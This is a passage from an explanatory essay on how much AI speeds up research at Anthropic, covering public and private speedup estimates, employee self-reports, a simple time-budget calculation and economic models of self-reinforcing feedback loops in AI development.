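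Anthropic's earlier public account of how much AI sped up its research was more cautious than its private one. In August 2026, it said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the private version that a factor above 2 was plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

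Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

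Individuals can gain a lot while their company gains much less. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 54% of the original time, so the researcher works only 1.85 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would work only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, includes a similar limit in his model of how code output relates to research speed, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

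If Claude doubles the speed of research once and has no further effect, progress continues at a steady, higher rate but doesn't keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which progress keeps accelerating only if the feedback from earlier improvements is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of new discoveries. In the model, an industry can meet this condition even if no single company does, because companies learn from each other's improvements.

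Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The earlier advertising loop had a strength of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so it multiplied any initial gain by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. At a strength of 1 or more, the gains would sustain themselves.

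Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback loops in AI development aren't yet strong enough for that, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also warn that models may improve on the narrow benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

Different loops can reinforce each other. If AI-assisted research forms a loop with a strength of 0.4, that loop alone would multiply an initial gain by 1.67. Adding the user-data loop of 0.2 would bring the total strength to 0.6 and the multiplier to 2.5. A user-data loop that has little effect alone would matter much more at a company whose models also speed up its research. Dividing the credit between the two loops would be even harder, because removing either would take away much of the combined gain.

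The two routes also overlap. When an Anthropic engineer uses Claude to build a training task, the task is synthetic code, and the time saved speeds up research. If the engineer corrects Claude's work and the company trains on the correction, that correction is also usage data. But this feedback comes from the company's own staff, so it doesn't depend on how many customers the company has.
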